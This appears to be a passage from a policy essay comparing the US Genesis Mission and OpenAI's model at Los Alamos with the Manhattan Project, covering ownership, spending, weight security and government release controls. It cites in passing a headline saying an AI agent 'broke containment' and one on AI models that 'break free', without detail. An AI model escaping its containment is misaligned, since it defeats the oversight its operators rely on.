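Ross also wrote that Germany had abandoned its bomb by the time the Manhattan Project gathered momentum, while Klare dates the end of the German motive to May 1945. Both can be right, because Germany gave up on a bomb well before the Americans knew it had. In early 1942 the German army concluded that a bomb would come too late for the war, and the physicists went on with smaller-scale reactor research. The Americans obtained good evidence of this only in November 1944, when an intelligence mission called Alsos found German scientists' papers in Strasbourg.

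The Americans had good reason to start in 1942. German chemists had discovered fission, and the Allies could have lost the war if they had underestimated Germany's progress toward a bomb. By the end of 1944 that reason had largely disappeared, but the work continued.

The case for or against an AI race with China depends on Chinese models, chips and spending, not on Germany's failure to build a bomb. Outsiders can learn far more about Chinese AI than the Allies could about German physics, because Chinese developers release models that anyone can download and test. Ross wrote that Americans today cannot "invoke the specter of an existential adversary", but offered no evidence about China to support this.

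The German case shows why a government should check the evidence about a rival before it declares a race, and again later. By the time the Strasbourg papers turned up, the United States had built most of its bomb plants, and a project with that much money and work behind it was hard to stop.

Evidence about China was in dispute the week of the Los Alamos announcement. Howard Lutnick, Trump's nominee for commerce secretary, accused the Chinese company DeepSeek of stealing from America to build models that reportedly rivalled OpenAI's at far lower cost. Dario Amodei, the head of OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, wrote that people had exaggerated both the savings and the threat to American leadership, The Washington Times reported. Amodei had a commercial interest in the answer, but other experts can examine costs and performance. Wright cited no evidence on either when he declared the race four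 weeks later, nor did Trump's order when it repeated the claim in November.

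## Where the comparison holds and where it fails

When Wright and Trump compared AI to the Manhattan Project, they mostly meant that the work was urgent and that the United States had to win. Others have asked whether the two efforts are organised the same way, and in particular who owns the results.

### Owner, customer or regulator

Zhang Zhipeng argued in *Likening Trump’s AI mission to the Manhattan Project is sadly mistaken* (December 2025) that the United States had gone from "a sovereign owner to a mere tenant". Companies such as DuPont worked on the bomb, but the federal government took the land, set the goal and controlled the patents. Zhang contrasts this with two passages in the Genesis Mission order. One tells the energy secretary to secure access to proprietary data sets, and the other calls for policies on who will own and sell the discoveries. Zhang concludes that Washington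 is queuing like any other customer for services it does not own, control or even understand. The essayist at CAFE similarly wrote that the government owned the bomb but will build the Genesis platform with private partners, on commercial terms it has yet to settle.

Some staff at Los Alamos partly agree. Aric Hagberg, who leads the laboratory's computational sciences division, told Vox that for the first time on a really big scale "we find ourselves not in a leadership role here". Los Alamos scientists helped IBM design the Stretch computer in the 1950s, but there is no sign that the laboratory helped design o3. Jason Pruet, quoted by Los Alamos National Laboratory, said that the government must lead in "harnessing this technology for the public good". The two statements are compatible because a laboratory can lead in using a technology that others invented.

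"Tenant" poorly describes the laboratory's position on Venado, because OpenAI cannot lock Los Alamos out as a landlord could. The company has no connection to the closed network and cannot switch off the copy of o3 there. It may have a contractual right to withdraw the model, but the terms are not public. In practice, Los Alamos depends on OpenAI mainly for the next model.

Zhang was also writing before 27 February 2026, when the government used powers that no ordinary customer has. That day, according to Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents*, Trump and Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk to national security. They barred the company, and any business that used its products, from government contracts. Anthropic had refused to let the government use its models for domestic surveillance or for autonomous weapons beyond human control. Dispatches, which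 is harshly critical of the government, adds that other companies, notably OpenAI, quickly offered to take Anthropic's place.

In June the Commerce Department used export controls to ban foreigners from using Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic disputed the order but took both models offline, as Roytburg and Nolan (2026) report in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*.

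On 24 June, Altman told OpenAI staff that the government wanted GPT-5.6 to go first to a short list of trusted partners and would be "approving access customer by customer". Stan (2026), in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release*, traces the request to talks with two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science policy. On 26 June, OpenAI released the strongest version, GPT-5.6 Sol, to about 20 partners, each approved by the government, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 Sol to 20 government-approved partners in restricted preview*. OpenAI's own *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* mentions only that the company had shared the partners' participation with the government.

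A Commerce Department centre then tested the model further, and OpenAI announced that the model would go on general release on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) described this as a green light from the administration. A White House official objected that "no such permission is required or granted", and noted that Trump's executive order of 2 June had ruled out mandatory licensing. The official was right about the law, but OpenAI had just watched the government force a competitor's best models off the market, so it had good reason not to treat a request as optional. OpenAI also said publicly that it did not want this kind of process to become the "long-term default".

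Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, told Fortune that the government was creating "a backdoor licensing regime" from its existing powers. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, complained that the system had no consistent rules. Members of Congress made a similar complaint in August, while the White House and the companies were working on secret safety measures, according to Tucker (2026) in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*.

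In 2026 the government delayed models and restricted who could use them, which is more power than a customer has. But these are a regulator's powers, and they are narrower than an owner's. The companies still decided what to train and kept the weights, whereas General Groves could decide what DuPont built at Hanford. Zhang is right that Washington does not own the technology, but he understates how much control it has.

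Public ownership is still only a proposal. Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026) argues for it as a way to save the companies if investors abandon them. Such a rescue would have little in common with a wartime takeover.

### The money

Prices and the economy have both grown so much since the war that shares of national output are a better comparison than dollars. According to the Bureau of Economic Analysis, American output was $166 billion in 1942, $203 billion in 1943, $225 billion in 1944 and $228 billion in 1945. That adds up to $822 billion, and the Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion. Output in 2025 was about $31 trillion.

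| Spending | Amount | National output | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, 1942 to 1945 | $2 billion | $822 billion | 0.24% |
| First Genesis Mission funds, December 2025 | $0.32 billion | $31 trillion | 0.001% |
| White House pledge for AI in science, July 2026 | $5 billion | $31 trillion | 0.016% |

The last row gives a high estimate for the Genesis Mission because it assumes that agencies will spend the whole $5 billion in one year, counts all of it as Genesis money, and uses output for 2025, which was lower than in 2026. The share is still only about a fifteenth of the Manhattan Project's. To match the wartime effort, the government would have to spend around $75 billion a year for four years. Supporters of the mission are asking for far less. The Washington Examiner's *An AI agent just broke containment. Congress needs a $3 billion response* calls on Congress to fund Genesis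 fully, but $3 billion is about 0.01% of output.

The table leaves out the laboratories and supercomputers that Genesis will use, which taxpayers have already paid for. The Manhattan Project had to build Hanford and Oak Ridge from scratch.

It also leaves out private money. In *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project*, the historian Joseph Martin and the philosopher Marta Halina put the project's cost at about $30 billion in 2019 prices and thought the world might take several decades to invest that much in AI. Amazon alone has since pledged up to $50 billion for AI and supercomputing infrastructure to serve the US government. So there is enough money in AI for a Manhattan Project, but most of it belongs to companies, which supports Zhang's point about ownership.

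### Plutonium and model weights

Geoff Fairchild, deputy director of the National Security AI Office at Los Alamos, sees a basic difference in how many people have the knowledge. He told Vox that only a handful of people understood nuclear energy in its early days, whereas with AI "everybody knows what's going on" and much of the work is open source. Governments could also keep tight control of uranium and plutonium.

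Li (2025), in *America's Genesis Mission*, makes a similar argument from Beijing. Li writes that technology, talent and capital now cross borders, so no country can monopolise AI, and that Chinese developers improved their algorithms despite American restrictions on chips. Li's state-linked institute has an interest in presenting such restrictions as futile, but anyone can download leading Chinese models, which is good evidence for at least part of the argument.

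Yet OpenAI sent o3's weights to Los Alamos in locked cases under armed guard. The weights are like the Manhattan Project's plutonium in that published research doesn't provide them, though it can explain roughly how to build a reasoning model, just as physics journals explained fission.

Model weights are much easier to steal than a plutonium core. Someone who took a core from Los Alamos would have had only one, and the laboratory would have noticed that it was missing. Someone who copies a model's weights leaves the original in place and can make as many more copies as they like. The thief still needs powerful chips to run the model, but does not need to build a production plant like Hanford. In July 2026, former officials told the House Intelligence Committee that American agencies had not kept up with China's efforts to steal technology (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Spies are targeting US AI labs,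 experts warn Congress*).

The historian Alex Wellerstein's account of the 1940s is a reason not to rely too much on guards. Wartime secrecy did not stop Soviet spies. After the war, he writes, American officials based their policies on the false belief that there was a single atomic "secret" and that they could keep their monopoly for a long time. A government that put all its effort into protecting OpenAI's weights could make the same mistake, because other developers can train comparable models.

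Governments may also try to restrict what developers publish. Uren (2026) reports in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that Washington and Beijing signalled in July that they would rein in open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Washington seemed certain to put some Chinese technology companies on a trade blacklist, and Beijing was considering export restrictions. If they go ahead, Fairchild's description will be less accurate for future models, but neither government can recall the copies people already have.

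### One weapon and a general tool

Mike Lang, Fairchild's superior, told Vox that it was a mistake to call AI a weapon or to treat its development as an arms race with China. He wants to keep the Manhattan Project's way of working, in which scientists from many disciplines pursue a common goal. His objection to calling AI a weapon is reasonable for AI in general, since the same model can help with cancer drugs and with computer code. It is less reassuring about Venado, where scientists use the model in their work on nuclear weapons and where Lang hopes it will help improve them.

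Reports in early July 2026 that American intelligence had likened AI models to atomic bombs go back to slightly different wording from one official, John Ratcliffe, the director of the CIA. At a conference held by Amazon's cloud business on 30 June, he said it would be "not misplaced" to call the models' capabilities "akin to digital nuclear weapons", according to Digital Journal's *CIA boss compares cutting-edge AI to nuclear weapons* (2026). Bursa's *Digital nuclear weapons* adds that he wanted unprecedented control over access to advanced models and was reorganising the CIA to focus more on cybersecurity.

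Ratcliffe was describing a danger, probably from cyberattacks, and his remark does not support organising AI research as the Army organised work on the bomb. He also exaggerated the danger from at least one model that worried officials that month. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol found the beginnings of attacks on the Firefox and Chrome browsers but did not produce a working attack. Later models are more capable, so that result is weak evidence about the danger now.

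Martin and Halina first object that the science is different. By 1942 physicists knew the principles behind a bomb and had clear technical problems left to solve, such as separating enough uranium-235 and getting plutonium to detonate properly. The Trinity test then showed clearly that the project had succeeded. Researchers have no comparable theory of intelligence and do not agree on a test for artificial general intelligence. Martin and Halina therefore thought a crash programme would be a risky investment.

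Their argument about risk is weaker now, because companies have since built very capable models without a theory of intelligence. The point about clear goals has held up better. It also helps explain a comparison some Los Alamos staff made to Vox between people who fear an AI catastrophe and the wartime physicists who feared a bomb would ignite the atmosphere. The physicists could settle their question with a calculation because they knew which reactions to check, but nobody has an equivalent calculation for AI.

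Los Alamos avoided having to define general intelligence by acquiring a finished model and applying it to particular tasks. Martin and Halina accept that success is usually easy to recognise in a narrow task, but point out that AI then becomes many separate projects, each with its own aims. This fairly describes the Genesis Mission, which has 297 research projects.

The Manhattan Project also differed in its people and motives. Refugees from Europe had joined a strong generation of American physicists, and the war let the government gather most of the relevant experts for one purpose. Today's AI experts work for competing companies, and OpenAI did not hand its researchers over to Los Alamos. Martin and Halina also doubt that any current fear about AI is as strong as the fear of a Nazi bomb.

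That fear is central to Wellerstein's case, too. People rarely called for "a Manhattan Project for" something during the Cold War, but the phrase became more common after the Soviet Union fell. By 2013 somebody was asking for a new one almost every week, for causes ranging from cancer to nutritional supplements. Wellerstein sees an obvious contradiction in these calls, because the original was secret and nobody could publicly call for it. Wellerstein would want another such project only against a threat as serious as a Nazi bomb seemed to be. For work that joins government laboratories, universities and companies, Wellerstein suggests the Human Genome Project as a possible model.

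The Genesis Mission is far more open than the Manhattan Project was, since Trump announced it publicly and Congress could refuse part of the money. Outsiders know very little about the terms and results of the work on Venado, so that work is closer to the Manhattan Project.

### Who decides how to use it

Martin and Halina find one strong similarity, which is that the people who build a technology often have little say in how others use it. The Franck Report, written by a group of Chicago scientists in 1945, predicted an arms race and urged the government not to use the bomb militarily, but the government did so anyway.

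Posner's *Are AI Scientists Reliving The Past?* (2026) also describes wartime scientists who saw the risks but lacked the authority to set limits, and compares them with AI researchers raising alarms now. Common Dreams' *Those Who Build the Doomsday Machines* (2026) argues nearly the opposite, that scientists have "considerable influence and agency" and so a responsibility to use them.

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon gives some support to both. The company could refuse to let the government use its models for surveillance and autonomous weapons, but it could not stop the government from punishing it or turning to a competitor.

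The comparison with the Manhattan Project works well on the question of control. OpenAI has limited control over the copy of its model at Los Alamos. It promised to review the uses of its models, but it cannot watch what people do with this one. It could decline to supply the next model, but that would not affect the one already there.

### A laboratory that buys computers

In most other respects, the agreement is more like the laboratory's past purchases of commercial computers than like the Manhattan Project. Los Alamos put IBM's punched-card accounting machines to secret use, just as it installed o3, which OpenAI developed for the general market, on a closed network. Cray gained prestige when a famous weapons laboratory tried its first computer, and OpenAI can expect some of the same benefit. The laboratory also already depended on suppliers for their next products. According to Vox, its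 supercomputers used to last five or six years and now last three to five.

Los Alamos tested the Cray-1 for six months against set targets for speed and reliability, and published the results. Neither the laboratory nor OpenAI has published anything similar for o3. Such a test would be harder to design because a language model can give a wrong answer that looks just like a right one. This difficulty is a reason to publish more about how the laboratory checks the model's work, at least on unclassified problems.

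For AI as a whole, Martin and Halina prefer a comparison with the electrical grid, which began in the private sector and grew piecemeal while people argued about its form and who should control it. The grid needed regulation before it could work on a large scale. The improvised controls of June 2026 look a lot like an early stage of that process.

People who think of Los Alamos mainly as the birthplace of the bomb may also miss a newer risk from the laboratories' ties to AI companies. CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs’ AI Partnerships*, an analysis by Jacob Wentz for the Washington think tank, explains how commercial spying could set off a nuclear scare. Companies and laboratories share data and computing tools on networks that are less secure than those for weapons work. A spy might break into one of these networks to steal an AI model and come across information related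 to nuclear weapons. American officials could then mistake the theft for reconnaissance of nuclear systems and retaliate more severely than they would against a commercial thief. Wentz notes that the prospect of harsher retaliation might also deter some spies.

Wentz raises such a mistake only as a possibility and gives no example. It is less likely to start with Venado, which is cut off from outside networks, although Wentz warns that isolated systems can still be hit by cyberattacks. The greater risk is in the unclassified systems that laboratories, universities and companies share, such as the Trump administration's proposed American Science Cloud. Wentz recommends strict identity checks for the cloud's users and wants the most sensitive data to stay inside the laboratories.

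Isolating Venado does not protect the copies of o3 that OpenAI keeps elsewhere. A spy who stole one of those copies would not learn what Los Alamos scientists had typed into theirs, but could study it for mistakes that the model might also make at Los Alamos.
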